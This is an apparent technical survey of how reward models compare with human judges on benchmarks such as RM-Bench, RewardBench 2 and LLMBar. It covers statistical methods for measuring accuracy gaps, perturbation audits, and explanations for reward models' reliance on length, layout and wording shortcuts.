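The third group supports the idea that reward models are weak at detecting which instruction an answer follows. For these 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote a deliberately unhelpful or incorrect answer to the original instruction, and the reward model scored 51.1%, or chance level. The team devised the last 46 pairs itself, and the model scored 32.6% on them. A second reward model, trained on labels from language models instead of people, averaged 31.1% over the four groups, so the failure isn't limited to models trained on human labels.

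GPT-4 scored 73.1% on the adversarial pairs with a simple prompt. Adding a few general rules, such as prioritizing honest execution of the instruction, raised the score to 80.8%, and the best prompt reached 82.8%. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the failures but gave them too little weight without these rules. Developers can't correct an ordinary reward model with a prompt, because its standards are fixed in training.

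Under the simple noise model, the two authors' agreement rates of 90% and 95% would imply individual accuracies of about 95% and 97%. These scores are high partly because Zeng and colleagues rewrote or removed pairs that had no objectively better answer. In AlpacaFarm, one of the sources of the natural pairs, annotators agreed only 66% of the time. Zeng and colleagues also observe that people, like language models, are often drawn to an engaging tone.

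Outside annotators seem to do much worse than LLMBar's own authors. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had three independent annotators compare answers in a sample of RewardBench pairs. In the Chat Hard category, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, they agreed with the benchmark's labels 72.4% of the time. The reward model trained on human choices got about 45% of all 419 LLMBar pairs right, so it trails LLMBar's authors by close to 50 points but may trail outside annotators by only about 27. The second figure is rough because the sample contained at most 200 pairs from all categories. Still, it suggests that a good part of the published gap is between careful experts and everyone else, including ordinary annotators.

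### The best scores in 2026

A Skywork-Reward-V2 model from July 2025 still appears to have the highest published scores on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues built it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The "40M" version in the table is an experimental release. Its training data include the family's usual 26 million pairs, plus pairs that the team first discarded and then reused with the labels reversed.

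| Model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024)** | 89.0 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| **Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025)** | 91.9 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| **Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025)** | 97.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| **The same, 40M version (2025)** | 97.6 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| **Qwen3.5-27B, generative judge (2026)** | – | – | 89.8 | 81.1 |
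| **Skill-RM, generative judge with tools (2026)** | – | – | 91.5 | 85.0 |

The last two rows come from *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model that consults checklists and runs checks before giving a verdict. With extra evaluation material for each item, the model's score on RewardBench 2 rises to 86.0%, still just below the 40M version.

On RM-Bench, the best reward model matches human judges or comes very close. Nobody has published human accuracy on this benchmark, but even perfect scores would put people only 4 points ahead on average and 6.5 points ahead on the hard comparisons. The difference in accuracy between easy and hard comparisons, which directly indicates reliance on style, has shrunk from 42 points for the best model of 2024 to 4 points for the current best.

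Other new reward models lag behind, with scores that would have been ordinary in 2024. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model scored 87.6% on easy comparisons and 42.4% on hard ones before any correction for bias. It was trained on the same Skywork collection as the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026), two 8-billion-parameter models scored 68% to 69% on RM-Bench and about 66% on RewardBench 2, though both use a reward model from 2024 as a fixed base.

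Better data probably explain much of the Skywork family's lead, but the starting model evidently matters too. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models had the same 26 million training pairs, yet the Llama model scored 16 points higher on the hard comparisons.

Reward models could trail humans by more on RewardBench 2. In most of its categories, a model must score the right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The 40M version scored 97.3% on safety and 99.2% on staying on topic, but only 67.8% on precise instruction following, which tests whether an answer obeys a specific instruction in the prompt. Most earlier reward models scored below 50% in that category. Without human accuracy on the same items, it's impossible to say how much of the remaining shortfall reflects the model doing worse than humans.

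Another benchmark, IF-RewardBench, suggests that instruction following is still a serious weakness. It has a judge rank several answers by how well they follow instructions, and scores the ranking with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an unrelated one. Chen and colleagues report 0.13 for the standard Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which averages 92.8% on RM-Bench. If there are no ties, a score of 0.13 means the model orders about 57% of pairs correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model, scored 0.51, or about 76% of pairs.

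## How to test whether a gap is real

Measuring how much the altered pairs in Contrast Instructions widened the 29-point gap between humans and the reward model requires both of their scores on the original and altered pairs. Judging how far chance could have moved the result also requires an estimate of sampling error.

### The growth of the gap

The formula for the growth of the human gap is:

growth = (people − model, altered items) − (people − model, clean items).

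Subtracting people's loss of accuracy from the reward model's loss gives the same number.

The table applies the formula to Contrast Instructions. People's accuracy on the clean pairs is missing, so the table uses an assumed value of 79%. In the simple noise model, the majority choice of three people would match another person's label 79% of the time if any two people agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's labelers did.

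| | Clean pairs | Altered pairs (response consistency) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 79% (assumed) | 82.8% | +3.8 |
| **Reward models** | 75.6% | 53.6% | −22.0 |
| **Human gap** | 3.4 | 29.2 | +25.8 |

Most of the growth in the gap comes from the reward models' 22-point fall, which Shen and colleagues measured. The rest depends on the assumption that people score 79% on the clean pairs. Each point added to that score lowers the growth by a point, so a human score of 90% would leave 14.8 points. People could plausibly do better on the altered pairs, since matching an answer to its question can be easier than choosing between two fair answers to the same question.

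Percentage points can mislead when people's accuracy starts close to 100%. Suppose an alteration lowers people's accuracy from 98% to 96% and a reward model's from 80% to 76%. The gap grows by 2 points, but people now make twice as many errors, while the reward model makes a fifth more. If a paper reports all four scores, readers can check both the change in points and the change in errors.

### Sampling error

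A human score from 100 items would have come out differently with another 100 items. The standard error, which is the typical size of such chance differences, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy of p on n items. For 82% on 100 items, the standard error is 3.8 points, and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 7.5 points either way.

A measured gap of 29 points is too large to be explained by sampling error in the human score. The true gap would be between about 21 and 37 points, provided that the reward model was scored on enough items to make its own error negligible. But a measured gap of 5 points could reflect anything from a 2.5-point lead for the reward model to a 12.5-point lead for people. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points takes about 230 human-judged items, and a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points takes about 460.

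The growth in the gap has a wider margin of error because it combines four scores. If people judged 100 clean pairs and 100 unrelated altered pairs, the margin in the Contrast Instructions example would be about 11 points, even if the reward models' scores had no error. On LLMBar, the gap grows by 37 points, with a margin of about 18 points, mainly because the human score on natural pairs comes from only 20 pairs.

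*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these statistics, cites work from 2020 showing that many standard test sets in language research are too small to detect the effects that papers claim.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but variants of one question are not. In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues make nine comparisons from each chat question. Their data table lists 129 such questions, although the text gives 183. At 70% accuracy, treating the 1,161 comparisons as independent gives a margin of error of 2.6 points. If all nine comparisons from each question always had the same result, the margin would be 7.9 points. The true margin is probably between the two.

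*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, instead of single paraphrases, and calculates the margin of error from the variation between the resampled scores. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a reported margin of 3 points is that much too small, it should be between 5 and 7.5 points.

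### The same items before and after

Chance has less effect on the gap when the altered items are versions of the clean ones. Suppose a reward model gets 80 of 100 clean pairs right and 75 of 100 altered pairs. If the two sets are unrelated, the margin of error on the 5-point drop is about 12 points, because the altered set may have been harder to begin with. If the altered pairs are versions of the clean ones, and the model went from right to wrong on six and from wrong to right on one, the margin is only about 5 points.

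In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a model that solves half of 164 programming problems has a standard error of 4 points. Comparing two models on the same problems, and averaging several attempts at each, cuts the standard error of the difference to 1 or 2 points. A reward model normally gives the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores doesn't help, but human judges vary, and averaging several of them reduces that noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that papers report such paired differences and their standard errors alongside the overall scores.

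Researchers can also calculate the growth of the gap item by item. They score each correct choice 1 and each wrong choice 0, subtract the model's score from the person's on each version, and then subtract the clean version's difference from the altered version's. An item contributes 1 if the person is right on both versions and the model is right only on the clean one. It contributes 0 if both are right on the clean version and wrong on the altered one. The average over all n items is the growth of the gap, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the item values divided by √n.

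In Contrast Instructions, a researcher could match items by prompt, so that a clean pair and an altered pair share the same prompt and preferred answer and differ only in the losing answer. Different people should judge the two versions, because anyone who has seen one may remember it when judging the other.

### A test for lost confidence

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test based on before-and-after comparisons. The test measures a reward model's confidence in the preferred answer rather than counting correct picks. Confidence here is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to that answer. The two answers about Schrödinger's cat had almost the same score, so confidence in the preferred one is barely above 50%.

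For each pair, the program calculates the loss in confidence by subtracting the confidence after the alteration from the confidence before it. Suppose five pairs show losses of 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and −0.02, where a negative loss is a gain. The average loss is 0.05.

To test whether luck could explain that average, the program flips the signs of the losses at random. If the alteration had no systematic effect, a loss of 0.10 would have been as likely as a gain of 0.10. Five pairs allow 32 combinations of signs, and only two give an average loss of 0.05 or more: the actual one and the one in which all five are losses. The p-value, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least this large, is therefore 2/32, or about 6%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

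With a hundred pairs or more, there are too many combinations to list, so the program tries B random ones and counts how many, c, give a result at least as large as the real one. The p-value is then (c + 1)/(B + 1). Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the p-value above zero and makes the test slightly conservative.

This method works even if the losses don't follow a bell curve, and Zang and colleagues found that they often don't. But it assumes that, without a real effect, a loss and a gain of the same size are equally likely.

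The test also reports an effect size, the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. In the example, it is about 1.1. A model fails if the p-value is below the threshold and the effect size exceeds a limit that the user chooses. Zang and colleagues treat the effect size as a measure of severity, but it depends as much on how consistent the losses are as on how large they are. An average loss of 1 percentage point with a standard deviation of 1 point gives an effect size of 1. An average loss of 10 points with a standard deviation of 40 gives only 0.25, although the larger loss would probably change far more rankings.

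If none of ten alterations harms a model, ten independent tests at the 5% level will still produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reduces this risk by comparing the k-th lowest p-value with 5% × k/10. It finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit and accepts the k lowest p-values as real effects. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted effects should be false. Suppose the five lowest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for those five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure accepts only the first four. Zang and colleagues use a version that sets looser limits for groups of alterations in which real effects seem common.

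### The audit of 26 models

Zang and colleagues audited 26 models on RM-Bench, including some generative judges whose word probabilities can serve as scores. They tested ten alterations, five to the prompt and five to the answers. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant loss of confidence on the chat pairs, as marked in the paper's results.

| Alteration | Models harmed, out of 26 |
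|---|---|
| **Prompt: quotation marks** | 2 |
| **Prompt: extra spaces around punctuation** | 3 |
| **Prompt: random username added** | 12 |
| **Prompt: random web link added** | 13 |
| **Prompt: typing errors** | 11 |
| **Answers: synonyms** | 20 |
| **Answers: longer version** | 4 |
| **Answers: headings and lists** | 9 |
| **Answers: translation** | 22 |
| **Answers: translation, expansion and formatting** | 11 |

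The paper's text reports that 21 of the 26 models failed to stay reliable under both prompt and answer changes, but its table shows significant losses from both kinds of change for only 15. Seven others had significant losses from answer changes alone, and the remaining four had none.

Some significance markings near the threshold also look doubtful. The accuracy changes listed in the appendix are multiples of 1/129, so each model evidently judged 129 chat pairs, and equal effect sizes should give roughly equal evidence. Yet the table marks an effect of 0.109 as significant for one model and doesn't mark an effect of 0.192 for another. With 129 pairs, an effect of 0.109 gives a p-value of about 11%. The main result for translation doesn't depend on such cases, because 16 models have effect sizes above 0.4.

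Results were much steadier in maths and code than in chat and safety. For each subject, the next table gives the share of the 260 combinations of model and alteration that the paper marks as significant.

| Subject | Pairs | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 129 | 41% |
| **Safety, harmless requests that sound dangerous** | 157 | 43% |
| **Safety, harmful requests** | 284 | 35% |
| **Maths** | 529 | 11% |
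| **Code** | 228 | 6% |

Without any correction, about 5% of tests would appear significant by luck alone, so most alterations did little detectable harm in code. The maths result is also convincing evidence of steadiness, because the maths set is four times as large as the chat set and should reveal smaller effects.

A steady model need not be accurate. A reward model that gave every pair a confidence of 50% would pass every test because its confidence would never change. Many of the audited models date from 2024, when even the best model on RM-Bench usually preferred a wrong maths solution if it was longer or better formatted. Some of the steadiness in maths may therefore come from models that were poor at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones even before the pairs were perturbed.

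### What the audit doesn't measure

A reward model can become less confident without changing which answer it scores higher. On the chat pairs, translation and synonyms each changed accuracy by less than 5 points for 23 of the 26 models. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama model, translation had an effect size of 0.549, but accuracy changed by only one pair in 129. These two alterations reduced confidence the most, yet they would hardly change the gap between models and people if people's accuracy stayed the same.

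Zang and colleagues regard confidence as the better warning sign, partly because it more closely tracked the performance of chatbots trained with the models. Across models, the correlation between confidence and the change in accuracy ranged from −0.50 to 0.67, depending on the subject and alteration. But some of the accuracy figures need checking. One model's accuracy reportedly changed by 57 points when the prompts had extra spaces around punctuation, while its average confidence hardly changed.

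The audit paper and its appendix also report no human judgments of the altered pairs, so the results can't show that reward models lost more confidence than people would have. For instance, the published translation example turns an English answer into Chinese, and a judge who reads only English would have to guess.

Other examples in the appendix suggest that some alterations changed which answers were right. One solution correctly gives the 23rd as a Tuesday in a month that starts on a Monday, but the longer version gives Wednesday. A reward model should be less confident in the longer version because its answer is wrong.

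In the synonym example, the rewrite corrected the wrong answer. The original answer describes flæskesteg, a Danish pork roast, as a "roast beef dish", and the altered answer describes it as roasted pork belly. The beef looks like a planted error. In RM-Bench's chat pairs, the wrong answer is a good answer with one such error added, so even light rewriting can correct it. Both answers are then right, and confidence should fall towards 50%.

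The human check of RM-Bench's original chat answers doesn't show whether the preference labels still hold after later rewrites, and nobody knows how many pairs are mislabeled. Wrong labels could help explain why synonyms seemed to do so much harm in chat.

Researchers could collect human judgments of both the clean and altered versions of each pair. If nine of ten people choose the preferred answer in the clean version and seven of ten choose it in the altered version, the human drop is 0.2. Researchers could subtract this from the reward model's drop in confidence on the same pair, then run the sign-flipping test on the differences. A significant result would show that the alteration affected the model more than it affected people.

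### What a human baseline needs

Papers often say little about how they obtained their human scores. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people taking the test.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what developers should disclose about a human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another point of comparison. These requirements would suit reward model benchmarks equally well.

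The judges shouldn't know how the researchers built the items, unlike the three authors who judged Contrast Instructions. They also need the knowledge the items require, such as fluency in both languages for translated answers. A low score from people who lack that knowledge would make the reward model look better than it is.

Human judges should get the same information as the reward model, which scores each answer without seeing the other. A person who sees both answers side by side can notice that they differ by a single word and concentrate on that word. For a strict comparison, each person would rate only one answer from each pair, and the researchers would compare the ratings. Side-by-side judgments are still useful for checking the labels, but they give people an advantage that the paper should mention.

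Each judge should receive clean and altered pairs in random order, with no sign of which is which. Judges should also be able to mark that neither answer in a pair is better. If they do this more often after an alteration, that would suggest the alteration had damaged the pairs.

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose people are right on 80% of both versions, one person judges each version, and the reward model switches between right and wrong on 15% of the pairs. If all errors are independent, measuring the gap's growth to within 5 points takes about 720 pairs, or 1,440 human judgments. Averaging three judges per version would reduce the pairs to about 400 but raise the judgments to about 2,400. It is therefore more efficient to spend most of the budget on new pairs and use several judges only on a smaller sample, to check for damaged items. For growth as large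 as the 26 points in the Contrast Instructions example, 100 pairs with one judge per version would be enough, since they would measure it to within about 13 points.

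## Why clean accuracy hides the weakness

A reward model can pick the right answer in most ordinary pairs without measuring how well either answer fits the prompt. Both answers usually address the prompt, so favouring the better-written one is often enough. The training loss doesn't penalise ignoring the prompt in these pairs, and shortcuts and easy pairs raise clean accuracy further. These causes explain much of what goes wrong when the prompt changes, but less of what goes wrong when only the wording changes.

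### A constant that cancels out

Suppose a developer adds an amount f(x) to every score, where f(x) depends only on the prompt. The new score is r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), and for two answers to the same prompt

r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected) = [r(x, chosen) + f(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + f(x)]

= r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so it stays the same for any f. Clean accuracy and response consistency stay the same too, because they also compare two answers to one prompt. Instruction consistency compares one answer under two prompts, and there the added amounts don't cancel:

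r′(x_A, y_A) − r′(x_B, y_A) = r(x_A, y_A) − r(x_B, y_A) + f(x_A) − f(x_B).

If f(x_B) is large enough, the answer scores higher under the wrong prompt. When each prompt appears in only one test item, a suitable f can move instruction consistency to 0% or 100% without changing the loss on any preference pair. Training on preference pairs therefore doesn't determine instruction consistency.

The loss permits this failure but doesn't cause it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give the same derivation in *Poolwise* and add that it can't predict how a trained model will respond to swapped prompts. Several models they tested were trained only on preference pairs, yet nearly always scored an answer highest under its own prompt. How a model scores an answer under a new prompt probably depends on the language model it started from and on its training data.

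Their experiments also show that the constant can matter in practice. They trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four answers per prompt from 0 to 4. One version was trained to match both the average rating for each prompt and the differences between answers. The other was trained only on the differences, so its scores could shift up or down from prompt to prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the differences-only version was slightly more accurate on pairs from the same prompt (76.1% to 75.3%). But when the researchers kept the top-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts, the answers it selected had an average human rating 0.118 points lower than the other version's. A developer who chose between the two by clean accuracy would have picked the worse one for selecting training data.

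In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models and subtracted a prompt-level average from every score. Rankings within each prompt stayed the same, so clean accuracy could not change, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest fall was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a model trained on preference pairs. Its prompt-level averages evidently contained useful information about the answers, though the loss did not require this.

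### A scorer that ignores the prompt

The added constant can't explain low response consistency, because it cancels out there as well. A model that gives each answer a fixed score, whatever the prompt, does fail that test. The table shows invented scores from such a model for four questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

| Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Right on the clean pair? |
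|---|---|---|---|
| **What is RAM?** | 2.4 | 1.1 | yes |
| **What is ROM?** | 1.8 | 0.9 | yes |
| **Subtractive primary colours?** | 2.1 | 1.4 | yes |
| **Additive primary colours?** | 1.5 | 1.7 | no |

Clean accuracy is 75%, about what a good reward model scores on real users' choices. The altered test keeps each question's preferred answer but replaces the rejected answer with the preferred answer to a similar question.

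| Question | Own answer | Similar question's answer | Right on the altered pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is RAM?** | 2.4 | 1.8 | yes |
| **What is ROM?** | 1.8 | 2.4 | no |
| **Subtractive primary colours?** | 2.1 | 1.5 | yes |
| **Additive primary colours?** | 1.5 | 2.1 | no |

Response consistency is 50%, as it would be for any other fixed scores without ties. Judging writing better would raise clean accuracy, perhaps to 90%, but response consistency would stay at 50%.

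The reward models Shen and colleagues tested came close to this pattern, averaging 75.6% on clean pairs and 53.6% on response consistency. A model that used the prompt correctly on about 7% of the items and ignored it on the rest would also score 53.6% on response consistency. The tested models can't have ignored the prompt completely, or they would have scored 0% on instruction consistency instead of 49.4%.

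A reward model can learn to score answers without using the prompt because each preference pair in training usually has its own two answers, which never appear with another prompt (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*). The loss falls whenever the model scores the preferred answer further above the other, even if it ignores the prompt.

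Checking answers against the prompt may also help little on ordinary pairs. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer. A small reconstruction error suggests the answer closely reflects the prompt. On 300 preference pairs from chat, mathematics and safety, the preferred answer had the smaller error only 48.7% of the time. If the measure is sound, preferred and rejected answers are about equally on topic, so a model can't tell them apart by topic. The measure probably misses finer mistakes, though, such as naming three animals when the prompt asked for two.

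### Evidence that models neglect the prompt

Mao and colleagues split the gap between two answers' scores into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answers, and a prompt-related part. To find the prompt-free part, d, they score the same two answers under many prompts and look for the value at which

average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − d) = 1/2.

Suppose the preferred answer leads by 2 points under its own prompt, by 1 point under a second prompt and by 0 under a third, and all three prompts count equally. Then d is 1, because σ(1), σ(0) and σ(−1) average exactly 1/2. Half of the original 2-point lead is prompt-free. (In the actual method, prompts count for more if they would be more likely to produce these two answers.)

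They applied random prompts to pairs from the training data of QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, and found that the gaps stayed centred on their original values. They conclude that the gap depends mainly on the answers, and warn that such a model can fail badly on new combinations of prompt and answer.

The first conclusion is sound, but the result is weaker evidence of failure than it appears. A model could score each answer for general quality and add 5 points if it fits the prompt. Two answers of quality 2 and 1 would then score 7 and 6 under their own prompt, and 2 and 1 under a random prompt. The gap is 1 in both cases, yet this model would get every Contrast Instructions item right as long as no two answers differed in quality by more than 5 points. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski similarly note that tests based on gaps cancel any change that both answers share.

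A training experiment by Mao and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They duplicated half of the pairs in SHP, a public preference dataset. In each copy, they reversed the label and added a sentence to the prompt that justified the reversal. For instance, if people had preferred the longer answer, the new sentence asked for the shortest possible response. A model that used the prompt could learn both the original and the reversed preferences, because the added sentence shows which applies.

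Ordinary training did not keep the original and reversed preferences apart. A reward model with 1 billion parameters averaged 52.0% on RewardBench when trained on the original pairs alone, and 46.4% when the reversed copies were included. On the reasoning category, it fell from 49.0% to 36.5%. Mao and colleagues found that the part of the reward gap that does not depend on the prompt had come to favour the answers people originally rejected. But even the model trained on the original pairs was barely above chance, so a larger model might have succeeded.

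Lu and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on a subtler kind of mismatch. They generated two longer versions of each preferred answer, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly. Their ordinary reward model chose the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, which is chance, while a model trained to give more weight to the prompt chose it 64.2% of the time. The test seems to use about 100 chat pairs, although 64.2% isn't a possible score on exactly 100. A sample of that size has a margin of error of around 10 points either way. Lu and colleagues report no human judgments of the two versions, so some of the drifting answers may have been just as good.

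### When the question is redundant

Reward models for mathematics can also work almost as well without the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a small reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Averaged over four sets of problems, a single solution was right 64.4% of the time, and the reward model's choice was right 66.5% of the time. When the researchers removed the question, the reward model's choice was still right 66.1% of the time.

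This model's scores depended on the question. Replacing the question's numbers with random ones, or swapping in a question from another solution, changed the scores more than deleting the question did. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models check whether a text is consistent without truly understanding the problem.

A simpler explanation would fit the same results. A written solution usually repeats the question's numbers and states the quantity to be found, so a reader can often spot a mistake without seeing the question. The question then adds little, unless it contradicts the solution. Also, all 16 solutions are attempts at the same problem, so the reward model never has to reject a correct solution to a different problem.

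The Bradley-Terry loss can't be the cause here, because these models were trained to predict whether a single solution is correct, which does constrain the score for each combination of question and solution. Evidently a model can come to rely mainly on the answer under other training methods too, if doing so seldom raises its loss on the training data.

### Shortcuts that work on the test as well

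Length is the standard example of a shortcut, a feature that tends to accompany good answers without making them good. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* observes that people usually prefer more detailed answers, and that detail takes more words. A reward model can learn to favour detail, length or a mixture of the two, and training on ordinary pairs does little to separate them.

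If the preferred answer is longer in 80% of the training pairs, a rule that always picks the longer answer will be about 80% accurate on test pairs from the same source. The same rule will be 50% accurate on pairs where length is unrelated to quality, and 20% accurate where the better answer is shorter in 80% of pairs. Its weakness shows only on test pairs where the link between length and quality differs from the training data.

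Mao and colleagues built a training set with this 80–20 split and tracked the model during training. The prompt-free part of the gap grew quickly for pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, and shrank for the others. The finished model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench. Concentrating the training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap raised the average to 55.8%, which supports the idea that the length rule had caused some of the model's errors.

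Surface features also help predict real preference labels. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic HH, first with the text alone and then with four extra numbers for each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request and how similar it is to the prompt. They evaluated the models by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Every model stayed below 0.74 with text alone, while the best reached 0.84 with the extra numbers.

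Three of the four features require no knowledge of the prompt. Refusals and toxicity can be good reasons to prefer one answer to another, so the improvement isn't all due to shortcuts. But the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so a higher score on them can't show whether the features would be reliable on other data.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on only the first 50% or 40% of every answer and found that they scored about as well on RewardBench as models trained on complete answers. Models trained on the first third or quarter scored only slightly worse. A model trained on such fragments can't have learned to check whether an answer reaches the right conclusion. It may have learned to recognise tone, layout or an early refusal. It could even have learned to recognise length, because cutting two answers by the same percentage leaves the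 longer one longer.

Changing the source of the test pairs can bring a near-perfect score down to chance. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary reward models on pairs of right and wrong mathematical solutions. The models scored 97.1% on new pairs from the same dataset, but 50.5% on chat and code. A high score on a test set that matches the training data may therefore not predict accuracy on a different set. The drop doesn't prove that the models had relied on shortcuts in mathematics, because judging chat requires other skills.

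Reward models that rely on shortcuts can fail on both kinds of altered test. In Contrast Instructions, both answers tend to have the features that preferred answers usually have, so those features no longer help. Other alterations keep the right answer the same but move the misleading clue, so the shortcut favors the wrong answer. This can happen when the correct and wrong solutions in reWordBench swap layouts. Jargon is probably one such shortcut in ordinary chat, since reward models choose answers with jargon far more often than people do.

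### Sensitivity to exact words

A paraphrase can leave length, layout and topic almost unchanged and still alter a reward model's ranking. Razin and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation, but it applies mainly to one type of reward model.

Most of the reward models discussed so far are explicit, meaning that a layer added to the language model produces the score. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score comes from the probability that a language model gives to the answer:

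r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π is the language model after preference training, π_ref is the same model before that training, and β is a fixed positive number. An answer that training made twice as probable scores about 0.69β, and one that it made less probable scores below zero. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train chatbots without a separate reward model, produces an implicit reward model of this kind.

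Both types can learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, but what they learn spreads differently to other answers. Write h for the internal representation of a prompt and answer. If training adjusts only the added layer, one step on a preference pair changes the explicit score of some other answer in proportion to

h(other) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)].

Training on a preference pair raises another answer's score if that answer's representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so what a model learns about "Yes, I agree" should also apply to "That matches my view".

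In an implicit model, the change in an answer's score also depends on which words the answers share. Suppose training makes "Yes" a more probable reply to some question. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so some other replies become less probable. If "Sure" is one of them, its score falls, even though it means the same as "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-word answers, assuming the internal representations stay fixed. If neither word in a test pair appeared in training, the difference between their implicit scores never changes during training, and accuracy stays at 50%. An explicit model can rank the same pair correctly if the representations are well organised.

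A further experiment used longer answers and did not hold the models' representations fixed. The prompts asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement, and the preferred answers expressed agreement. Both types of reward model learned to rank the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored only about 2%. Training had reversed the implicit models' preferences on the paraphrases, even though the meaning was unchanged.

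The difference was much smaller with real chat data. The table shows the average accuracy of reward models built on six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and trained on a public set of rated chatbot answers.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Same dataset** | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| **Answers paraphrased or translated** | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| **Mathematics and code** | 62.1% | 72.0% |

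Razin and colleagues describe implicit models as less robust to changes in wording. These models did score lower on the altered answers, but they also scored lower on the originals. Paraphrase and translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, so the explicit models were less robust when measured by the drop in score. On mathematics and code, the implicit models scored about 10 points higher than the explicit ones.

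The mathematics experiment fits the theory better. After training on mathematical solutions, explicit and implicit reward models both scored about 97% on new pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics items, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. However, layout alone reveals the right solution in these items, which may have helped the explicit models.

Implicit models can learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones. Razin and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which a good answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but never produced a valid route themselves. This is evidence against some researchers' suggestion that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as judge them.

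Implicit models also seem worse at matching an answer to a changed request. In *RMGAP*, where the prompt determines which of several styles is right, an explicit model from the Tulu 3 family picked the right answer in 62.7% of comparisons and its implicit counterpart in 55.4%. Reliance on particular words could contribute to this gap, but *RMGAP* doesn't test the cause.

None of this explains why explicit models lost 8.7 points. Paraphrasing an answer may change their internal representations more than it changes the meaning, so the added layer gives two equivalent answers different scores. This conjecture is reasonable, but Razin and colleagues set out to explain the difference between the two types of model rather than the weakness they share.

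### Easy pairs and narrow leads

An average can combine excellent accuracy on easy pairs with near-chance accuracy on hard ones. RewardBench shows this contrast by separating ordinary chat pairs from the more difficult Chat Hard pairs.

| Ordinary reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mao and colleagues, 8 billion parameters** | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| **Lu and colleagues, 2 billion parameters** | 97.8% | 54.8% | 76.3% |
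| **Lu and colleagues, 9 billion parameters** | 96.4% | 63.4% | 79.9% |

All three models would score between 72% and 80% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of pair. The 8-billion-parameter model would be nearly perfect on half the test and at chance on the other half, but its overall score would look like moderate skill on every pair. Difficulty isn't the only reason for the low Chat Hard scores, because many of those pairs are deliberate traps from LLMBar.

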